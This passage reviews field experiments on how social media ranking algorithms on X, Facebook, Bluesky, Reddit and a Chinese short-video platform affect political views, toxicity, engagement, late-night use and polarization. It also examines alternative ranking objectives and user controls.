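In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". This let Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, test the effects of switching feeds in either direction without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and answer a second survey. Of the 4,965 who finished, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one before the experiment.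 About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, engagement was 0.14 standard deviations higher for those assigned to the ranked feed than for those who stayed on the chronological one. The ranked-feed group also moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on an index combining all the questions about policy and current news. These questions covered policy priorities such as immigration and crime, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the war in Ukraine.

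This effect is small. If answers followed a bell curve, there would be about a 53% chance that a random person switched to the ranked feed was more conservative on the index than a random person who stayed on the chronological one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But the result is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.004), and combining the questions into one index guards against picking out whichever answer happened to change.

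People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not become less conservative. The index moved 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Based on the P value, the 95% interval is about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal as large as the original shift. Their engagement fell by 0.06, which was not quite statistically significant. Neither this switch nor the reverse one affected people's well-being or a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization.

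The raw percentages show the asymmetry more plainly.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

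After seven weeks on the ranked feed, the newcomers gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along, while people who had never switched it on answered differently. One would expect this if the ranked feed changes opinions fairly soon after people start using it and the change lasts. In that case, Guess and colleagues would have found no effect on Facebook even if its ranking had once changed opinions, because they only switched the ranking off.

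The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to test these differences reliably.

### What the ranked feed contained

A browser extension collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in the ranked and chronological feeds. Ranked posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for chronological posts. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only slightly higher in the ranked feed, at 33% compared with 32%. The largest political change was in the types of accounts shown. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

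Switching feeds therefore changed several things at once. People may have become more conservative because they saw more conservative posts, because they saw less news, or because activists argue more persuasively than reporters. The experiment measures the combined effect of all the changes, including posts from accounts that people didn't follow, so it can't show how much particular terms in X's ranking formula contributed.

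It also can't show why X's ranking favoured conservative posts. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months by then, and Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the owner's preferences. But they also cite earlier research which found that Twitter's ranked feed, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. A formula that rewards engagement could do this without anybody intending it, if conservative posts drew more likes and replies.

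The recommender in the X experiment changed what its users thought, which is close to what Russell worried about. But he argued that a system would learn to change people because they would then click more, and nothing in the X data suggests that the algorithm chose posts for their effect on opinions. A myopic ranker that promoted popular posts would have changed the same opinions as a side effect.

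### Why switching it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people began to follow. The ranked feed includes strangers' posts, and some users follow the strangers they like. If they later return to the chronological feed, they also see those accounts' posts there.

Participants who switched to the ranked feed followed a larger number of conservative accounts, by 0.17 standard deviations, especially those of activists. They did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts or news outlets. Participants who switched the ranked feed off kept following mostly the same accounts.

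The extension provided a more direct test. It recorded the chronological feed even of people assigned to the ranked one, which showed what they would see if they switched back. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The same comparison showed no difference before the experiment began.

This evidence comes from small groups. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study, and about a quarter of participants had started on the chronological feed. The 3.7-point rise in the share of people following any conservative account is about ten people in a group of roughly 280. That rise is also smaller than the 7.4-point change in views of Ukraine's president, which suggests that some people changed their minds without following their first conservative account. People who already followed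 some conservative accounts may have added more, but the new accounts probably don't explain the whole change in views.

Opinions can also last without the feed reinforcing them. Someone who spent July reading that the investigations into Trump were a political attack might still believe it in September, whatever she reads in the meantime. To separate this from the effect of followed accounts, researchers could switch people to the ranked feed for seven weeks and then back to the chronological one, and remove the accounts followed during those weeks for a random half of them. If the opinions lasted in both halves, that would show the accounts weren't needed to sustain them.

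A simpler possibility is that the two groups contain different kinds of people. Anyone using the chronological feed in 2023 had chosen it over the default. These users were older and better educated on average, and more of them came to X for news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead people both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently to a ranked one.

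If ranking affects people by shaping which accounts they follow, this may explain why experiments in which people left Facebook altogether have found some political effects. Leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking. Offering a chronological feed would then not undo the effects of ranking for users whose list of followed accounts it has already shaped.

Affective polarization did not change in any of these comparisons. In a separate experiment, however, researchers re-ordered posts on X by how much partisan hostility they expressed, and this changed how people felt about the other party.

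### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that removed only toxic content, whereas switching the whole ranked feed on or off changes thousands of posts in many ways. In summer 2022, the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension only monitored for the first two weeks. For the next six, it hid toxic posts and comments from a random half of the participants, usually within half a second of loading.

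The extension hid any text that a published machine-learning model scored above 0.3 for toxicity. (Jiménez-Durán gives the threshold as 0.2 in an article for ProMarket.) The score estimates what fraction of people would call a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. The extension removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared, and cut the average toxicity score of what people saw by 73%.

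The advertisements and instructions never mentioned toxicity, and when the extension hid a toxic post, the posts below moved up to fill the gap. The platforms couldn't detect the change either, because the extension edited the page after it reached the user's browser. Their rankers kept selecting posts that were as toxic for the treated group as for everyone else. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to seeing less toxicity while the ranking stays the same.

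Participants used the platforms less. An index of engagement, which included time, reactions, posts and advertisements seen, fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, where the effect was strongest, people spent 9% less time and saw 27% fewer advertisements. The change in minutes was small, at 1.3 a day, because the extension counted only desktop use. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, so they may not have spent any less time online.

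The average toxicity of people's own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. A ranking that shows people more insults may therefore also lead them to write more insults, which the algorithm can then rank.

Hiding 7% of the posts an engagement-maximising system chose might reduce engagement whatever those posts contained, and the experiment had no comparison group in which random harmless posts were hidden. In response, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a finding from Meta's 2020 collaboration that showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources did not reduce their time on Facebook. They also ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% increase, although doing so took time and earned them nothing. This makes it much more plausible that toxicity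 itself holds people's attention.

### What this means for a system rewarded for engagement

If people engage more when posts are toxic, a ranker that predicts engagement will promote such posts without classifying them as toxic. Designers can lower the score of toxic posts, but this will reduce engagement.

Launch decisions can also keep toxic content in the feed. If Facebook had run an A/B test of the same filter and judged it by time spent or advertisements seen, the filter would have scored worse. Facebook would then have kept the more toxic feed without anyone deciding that users should see insults. For a similar reason, the company had weakened its demotion of posts that users considered bad for the world.

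Six weeks may be too short to judge the filter's cost to the company, however. Toxic posts might reduce activity only slowly, as clickbait and low-quality pages did in Facebook's two-year experiment. The filter could recover that cost over two years, but the six-week experiment can't show whether it would.

The effect of toxic posts on users' welfare is even less clear. People chose to use the filtered platforms less, which implies that the filter made them worse off only if, as revealed preference assumes, they choose what is best for them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give a counterexample, in which someone dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments beneath them, so more toxicity increases her engagement while making her worse off.

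Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tried to measure this in a survey experiment by asking people how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. There was only suggestive evidence that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a comparable neutral one. They wanted no more for reading a post with swearing but no hate than for a cleaner version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. The paper's abstract, revised in May 2026, still includes the finding about curiosity but no longer mentions welfare.

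In a follow-up, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested a similar extension with 664 desktop users, again for six weeks, in two waves, one during the 2024 US election campaign. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among people for whom it hid toxic posts. The researchers suggest that these people may have felt lonelier, or may have thought less well of their own morals when they saw fewer people behaving badly. If this result holds up, lower use and worse reported mood would both count against the filter, though it might still benefit the people whom toxic posts insult.

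### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

The rankers in the toxic-content experiment couldn't detect the intervention, so they learned nothing from it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied an intervention that the recommender could learn from. The experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where the average user gets about 400 recommendations and spends 1.8 hours a day. The platform wanted to discourage late-night viewing, so it asked 28 celebrities to record videos of under thirty seconds telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

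From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform gave these videos a bonus for a random 10% of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the score of a reminder became

score = usual score + b

where b is a fixed amount that the platform has not disclosed. The bonus didn't guarantee a place in the feed, but it could lift a reminder past other videos. Once the feed had shown a user one reminder, the bonus ended for that user. Everyone else's videos were scored in the usual way.

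Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group. The feed showed at least one reminder to 18.5% of treated users and 2.3% of control users. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the large majority of treated users who never saw a reminder. If the whole difference in late-night use came from users who saw a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93%.

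The increase outlasted the campaign.

| | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| One week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| Four weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| Eight weeks later | +3.6% | no detectable change |

(The figures for the campaign week differ slightly from those above because this analysis adds up each user's whole week.)

Several checks suggest that the bonus caused the change. The two groups had used the app equally in the week before. Among users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, and so could not receive the bonus, the groups did not differ. The time people spent on live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, did not differ either.

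The reminder may have worked for some people. Among those who hadn't used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, treated users spent slightly less time on it during those hours, though the difference was only marginally significant.

### How one video could change the feed for weeks

Luo and colleagues argue that the reminder gave the recommender new data about users' preferences. Before the campaign, it underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and similar ones. It rarely showed these users such videos, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The bonus made it show them one, the users responded, and it changed their feeds accordingly. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. Unlike the deliberate exploration in bandit algorithms, it was an unintended effect of the campaign.

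Their model describes this with a user's true preference for a kind of content, θ, and the share of the feed that the platform gives it, λ. The quality of the match is

match = 1 − (θ − λ)²

which is highest when the share equals the preference. The platform doesn't know θ and sets λ to its current estimate. New data move that estimate part of the way towards the truth:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × θ

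where ω is larger when the data are more informative. Since changing the feed has a cost, the platform keeps the old share unless the estimate has moved by more than some threshold.

In an invented example, the user's preference is 0.5, the platform's estimate is 0.2 and the threshold for changing the feed is 0.1. Ordinary viewing is uninformative, with an ω of 0.1, so it moves the estimate by only 0.03, to 0.23, and the feed stays the same. If each week's data were equally weak and the platform started again from the old estimate, the feed could stay the same indefinitely. A campaign with an ω of 0.5 moves the estimate by 0.15, to 0.35, which is enough to change the feed. When the campaign's bonus ends, the feed keeps the new share, and the match improves from 0.91 to 0.98.

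The feeds changed roughly as this account predicts. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations devoted to games rose by 3.9% relative to the control group, anime by 2.5% and sports by 1.3%, while the shares for books, cars and news fell. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's earlier feeds tended to gain more. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the recommender choosing better videos within each one.

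Luo and colleagues consider the alternative explanation that the reminders advertised the celebrities and similar entertainment. Advertising should have made people most eager to watch the kinds of video closest to celebrity content, but the increase in how often people watched what they were offered did not follow that pattern. If the celebrities had made people fonder of the app in general, live viewing should also have increased. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't rule out advertising completely.

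Some details fit their account less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, much less than games, although the recommender had supposedly learned most about that category. They also report that celebrity recommendations rose most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of such content, where the recommender had most to learn, but none of the estimated differences between user groups is statistically significant.

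The direction of cause is also uncertain. If people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m. than at noon, anything that keeps them up later would raise the share of games in their daily feeds, even if the recommender had learned nothing new about them. The change could last for weeks if a week of late nights shifted their sleep. Comparing feeds at the same hour would help separate this effect from the recommender's learning. A better test would show the reminders to two groups but exclude one group's responses from the training data. If only the other group kept watching later, the recommender's learning would be responsible.

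### Better matches or worse nights

Even if the recommender learned as Luo and colleagues propose, that wouldn't show whether users gained. They describe the new recommendations as better matched to users' preferences, but they assume in their model that people watch more whenever the match improves. More viewing is evidence of a better match only if one accepts that assumption.

Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, late-night use could have increased for two reasons. The recommender may have found videos that people valued more, giving a bored viewer with no reason to get up early a better night. Or it may have found videos that were harder to stop watching, so that people lost sleep they would rather have had. Either would also make people more likely to watch the next video. The second explanation is more worrying late at night than it would be at noon, but some of these users may work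 shifts and sleep during the day.

Total use is no better a guide. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still higher, but total use was not detectably higher. By then, people may have shifted viewing from the evening to 3 a.m. A company that tracked only total hours would detect no remaining effect, even though its users could still be going to bed later.

The platform aimed to reduce late-night viewing, but its recommender scored videos only by predicted viewing time, likes and shares. It could therefore use people's responses to the reminder only to increase those three measures. If the ranking objective had also penalised viewing after a reminder, the recommender could have learned from the same responses to show these users fewer videos at that hour.

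Luo and colleagues do not determine the effect on welfare, and they suggest adding surveys or measures of well-being to future experiments. The platform could have asked a random sample of both groups each morning how they had slept and whether they were glad they had stayed up.

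## Field experiments with other ranking objectives

Some researchers have written their own ranking objectives and tested them on people's real feeds. They found two ways to do this without a company's cooperation. Bluesky, a network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds for its users. On other platforms, a browser extension can re-order posts before the user sees them.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

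The most direct test of engagement as an objective is a study that William Brady, a professor of management, and his colleagues published in Nature in 2026. They built three Bluesky feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of them for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, one feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, in imitation of X and Meta, and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", ranked the most prolific accounts lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

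The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Northwestern University gives the same figures for political content. But Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3%, so the 80% probably applies only to outrage. Outrage and political content increased the most, while intergroup, moral and emotional posts as a whole increased by 5.1% before the election and 23.1% after it, according to an online summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

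People on the engagement feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. They also underestimated others' tolerance of toxic posts, which the researchers had not expected. Brady suggests that toxic posts often appear with many objections, so readers conclude that their network disapproves.

The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts or with intergroup, moral and emotional ones. It attributes the spread of such posts to small groups who write and respond to them, and to rankers that promote the posts as if this activity showed wide appeal.

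If that is right, inaccurate prediction is part of the problem. A ranker that accurately predicted each person's own likes and replies would probably show little outrage to people who never respond to it. X and Meta have far more data for such predictions than a research team does, so their feeds might show these people less outrage. But their feeds might show more if these people pause to read outraged posts they would never like or share, because X and other platforms count such pauses. The experiment therefore tested only one imitation of an engagement ranker, and the platforms' own rankers may have a larger or smaller effect.

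The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and its users judged more accurately how acceptable other people found toxic posts. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only reduced the influence of extreme users. This is hard to reconcile with Northwestern's description, in which the feed also acted directly on toxic and constructive posts. If it did, the designers built the feed to reduce toxicity, and the experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from limiting the influence of prolific accounts. Users could also evade the two parts in different ways, by spreading their posts over several accounts or by expressing contempt without the insults that a toxicity classifier recognises.

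The chronological feed also showed people less contentious content than the engagement feed, and it needs no classifier. Companies have avoided it because people use it less. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook tried a mostly chronological feed, time spent had dropped 3% after ten days and was still falling. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A new objective therefore has to compete with engagement ranking on use as well as the quality of what people see.

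### Moving hostile posts up or down

The feeds on Bluesky differed in many ways at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed the position of only one kind of post on X. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

The experiment's browser extension sent each participant's "For You" feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes. These included hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

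In summer 2024, 1,256 people completed one of two parallel experiments. In the first, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a random half of the participants. In the second, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds that matched the reader's politics. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the extension did not change the feed for the first three. The table compares treated participants with those whose feeds the extension did not re-order.

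| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Rate of likes, control and treated | 4.96% and 4.15% | 4.48% and 5.46% |
| Rate of reposts, control and treated | 0.74% and 0.46% | 0.52% and 1.07% |

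The 95% intervals for the two changes in warmth run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from −4.79 to −0.17, so either change alone could be close to zero. Together they are more convincing, because the two experiments used different people and moved feelings in opposite directions. Questions placed inside the feed gave similar results. Few participants can have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, as 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

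Piccardi and colleagues liken these shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. The comparison shows how slow that rise has been, but it doesn't mean the effect would last three years. In the final survey, which participants answered the day after the experiment ended, the differences in anger and sadness were no longer detectable.

None of the differences in likes, reposts or time spent was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that re-ranking can probably work with little effect on engagement. The table gives only limited support for this conclusion. When the extension moved hostile posts down, the rate of likes was 16% lower and the rate of reposts 38% lower. Both rose when it inserted hostile posts. A company would want to know whether such differences were real, but a week with a few hundred people in each group was not enough to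 tell. The earlier experiment that hid toxic posts did find a small loss of engagement over six weeks.

Hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts overall got more than non-political posts. A ranker that maximises engagement could therefore fill a feed with hostile posts just by promoting political ones.

This objective is closer than a click count to what concerned the researchers, but it is still a proxy. The classifier scores the text of a post, so it might miss a sneering photograph with a neutral caption. It also flags a post only if the text expresses four attitudes at once, so a writer who learned this could avoid being flagged by expressing three.

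### Five rankers for six months

A week is too short to tell whether people get used to a new feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer experiment, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension altered Facebook, X and Reddit simultaneously for desktop users. They chose three ranking algorithms through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. They then randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to the platforms' usual ranking.

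| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that classifiers rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a liberal who doubts the case for immigration | Not significant |
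| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Diverse Approval differs most from the usual weighted sum. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find each post, and did the same for an average Democrat. The post's score was the lower of the two ratings. A post rated 5 for Republicans and 2 for Democrats therefore scored 2 and ranked below one rated 3 for both. Averaging would have given the first post 3.5 and ranked it higher. Taking the lower rating prevents one side's enthusiasm from offsetting the other side's dislike. But the ratings were a model's predictions, and the team did not systematically check them against real people.

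Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random person with an altered feed would have about a 50.8% chance of being less polarized than a random person with the usual one. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, so effects of this size are normal and only very large experiments can detect them. Even with more than 9,000 people, Stray and colleagues could not reliably tell the rankers apart, so the table does not show that adding news works better than Diverse Approval.

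In the longer experiment, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, because people grew both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Somebody who values her party may not see the cooling towards it as an improvement. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things, since the 2.1 covers only feelings towards the other party.

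General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change detectably. Add News did not raise news knowledge either, though its designers built it mainly to do so.

### Whether engagement was sacrificed

The paper's full title describes reducing polarization "without sacrificing engagement". That is accurate for X, where time spent rose by 19 seconds a day, but not for Facebook or Reddit, where it fell by 22 and 12 seconds.

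These amounts are small, but large enough to matter to companies. If someone spends 20 minutes a day on Facebook at a desktop, 22 seconds is nearly 2% of that time. YouTube's engineers reported gains of 0.24% and 0.85% as successes. Facebook had already weakened one such change to keep people opening the site, so it might well reject these rankers.

The rise in time spent on X is the best evidence for the title claim of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. If a platform's ranking already maximised time spent, one would expect an outsider's re-ordering to reduce it. If X gained time instead, its own ranking was not the best available even for the company, and a change could benefit both X and society. But the extension altered all three sites at once, so some people may have moved to X because they liked Facebook or Reddit less.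 Applying each ranker to one site at a time would separate these explanations. Time on X also fell significantly under one ranker, Diverse Approval. The team says it does not know why the platforms differed.

Users reported slightly worse experiences. An index of their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, a larger change than the fall in polarization and one with stronger statistical evidence. The index was based on whether users said that, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen content that was bad for the world. Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064) accounted for most of the fall.

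The team offers several explanations. It had not tested the rankers on users beforehand, news about political opponents can be unpleasant, and some rankers replaced posts that people valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. The index may also be a poor measure of a feed with more news. Someone who reads an accurate report of a massacre could reasonably say that she had seen something that affected her badly and still be glad to know about it.

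Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did best on the two measures together, since it reduced polarization without a significant decline in experiences, but it also reduced time on Facebook and Reddit. The results better fit a milder version of the title's claim, that engagement losses need not be large. Stray and colleagues conclude something close to this.

### Ranking by values that users choose

In all these experiments, researchers decided what the feed should promote. A user may disagree with them that she should feel warmer towards the other party. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, led by Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and Dora Zhao, lets users decide what their feed promotes.

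A language model labels each post for the 19 basic values from the psychological list that Epstein and colleagues used in their audit of X. The user gives each value a weight, through a questionnaire or by moving controls and watching the feed change. The system combines the labels and weights into a score for each post and sorts the feed by that score. For example, if the score were a simple sum and a user gave caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5, a post about neighbours cooking for a sick man would score 1 for caring, and a post about a promotion would score −0.5 for achievement. A nurse's post about an award for her work expresses both values, so it would score 0.5.

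Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues tested the method in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people. Each participant saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, one ranked by their values and the other by X, and had to say which was which. People could tell them apart, but less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. This difficulty levelled off as they adjusted more values.

The two orders were almost unrelated. A pair of posts appeared in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a random shuffle.

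These results show that users can recognise the controls' effects. They don't show that people would keep using such a feed or be better off with it, because participants compared feeds rather than using them for weeks. Milli and colleagues built a stated-preference feed from people's ratings of tweets, and it had hidden side effects. A feed built from values could have its own.

The method also detects the values a post expresses, which can differ from how its author behaves. A company that pollutes a river could post about its love of nature, and the post would rise in the feeds of people who care about nature. If users set their own weights, those weights would be harder to corrupt than the labels. The paper discusses the danger that a platform or government could use the same system to impose values on everyone.

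### Survey answers and quality scores inside companies

Companies can test ranking objectives on phones and on far more people than researchers can recruit. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a workshop with seven platforms, five of which were already using survey questions about individual items.

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" to its ranking of political content. Views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it trained a model to predict dislike from small signs of disapproval, such as clicks on the cross in a post's corner. Ranking with this model raised the "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. These results come from internal documents. The rise in the survey measure is partly circular, since people who dismiss a post will probably also say it wasn't worth their time. The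 fall in inflammatory content is more informative, because Facebook measured it separately.

Facebook also changed its ranking objective for political posts. In 2021 it stopped ranking them higher in the feed for being likely to get comments or shares. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health content differently.

It is less certain whether using such signals improves long-term retention. Several companies said that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with it, but their other surveys did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Even a correlation would not show that ranking by the answers makes people stay. The participants were more confident about quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is viewing it. The best public example is the Facebook users whose feeds were ranked without some of these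 scores and who became less active after two years.

Surveys are harder to manipulate than clicks because the company picks respondents at random, so a creator can't get friends to answer. But once a model predicts everyone else's answers, creators can learn what the model scores highly, just as they learned what got clicks. YouTube's satisfaction surveys have the same weakness.

The company can also shape a survey's results by how it words the question. Participants said that "does this post make you angry?" and "would this post make people angry?" often get significantly different answers. Some platforms tried various wordings to find one that matched their existing measures of quality. According to former employees, Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. This may have been a sensible way to find a useful signal, but it means that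 when Facebook said users considered a post bad for the world, it had chosen the question partly based on which posts would be demoted.

Another signal is approval from people who usually disagree, which is the idea behind Diverse Approval. In 2020 Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with one side. One party's supporters would struggle to manipulate this signal with an ordinary campaign, since more likes from the same side don't help, but someone with fake accounts on both sides could still manufacture agreement. Even without manipulation, a post about an injustice that only one party recognises would rank low however accurate it was.

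### Controls that users set themselves

Many platforms also let people adjust their own feeds, for example by muting a word. In December 2025 Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, which lists topics the app has inferred a person likes in its short videos and lets them ask for more or less of each.

Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms no more than a few percent of users use any control over ranking other than following accounts. One company increased participation as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find. The default matters even more. At Meta, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left the numbers hidden when hiding was the default. Neither figure measures how many people would prefer to see the numbers if they thought about it.

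Bluesky gives users more choice than a control panel does, because they can pick a whole ranking algorithm made by someone else. Quelle and Bovet (2024) found that only 139,000 of its 5 million users, or 2.8%, had publicly liked any of these feeds, and that the average feed had two likes. These figures probably understate how much the feeds are used, since people can pin a feed to their home screen without liking it. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building software for feeds like theirs on Bluesky and related apps, but the people who choose a feed designed to reduce hostility may be those who need it least.

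Topic controls also can't express preferences within a topic. If a user wants political news without outrage, asking for less politics reduces both, and asking for more increases both if the system still ranks posts within the topic by engagement. Staff at the workshop hoped that a language model could let people describe such preferences in ordinary sentences, but doubted that many would do so, because few people use button controls.

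A control is harder for others to game if it changes only the feed of the person who uses it. If Instagram used a person's topic choices only for her own feed, nobody else would gain if those choices were false. Blocks and reports can affect what other people see, and groups have coordinated them to push down posts they oppose. Some platforms now cap the influence of these signals or give less weight to users who abuse them.

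### From a browser extension to a platform

The experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit changed feeds only on computers. Martin Saveski, who helped design the experiment with hostile posts, told Makin of Scientific American that building the tool for apps would be "technically more difficult". Participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which probably made the measured effects smaller. People who use social media at a desk may also respond differently from those who don't. Stray and colleagues looked for people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, and had to contact more than 250,000 to get 9,386 who kept the extension for a week. They found no sign that dropout rates differed between rankers, so the comparison between groups is sound, but the sample is unusual.

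The extensions also worked only with posts the platform had already chosen. The two "bridging" rankers could only re-order a few dozen posts from Facebook, Reddit or X, and those companies went on training their models for their own objectives. A platform that adopted a new objective would apply it to its entire pool of posts, where it could find many more constructive ones. But it would also select much more strongly for posts that the classifier had mistakenly scored too high, and noise with extreme values does the most damage when selection is strong.

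The bridging rankers were supposed to reward nuance, but the nuance classifier had poor training data and responded mostly to comment length. The team noticed this during the work and removed the classifier.

Creators had no reason to adapt in any of these experiments, because the new rankings reached too small a part of their audience to affect their success. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough for users to settle into the new feeds, but they expect larger effects if a whole platform made the change, because people who are less polarized would share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists would write more constructively to reach an audience. This is plausible, but the models of clickbait suggest that creators would also look for the easiest way to get a high score. If X had adopted the nuance classifier, the easiest way would have been to write longer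 comments.
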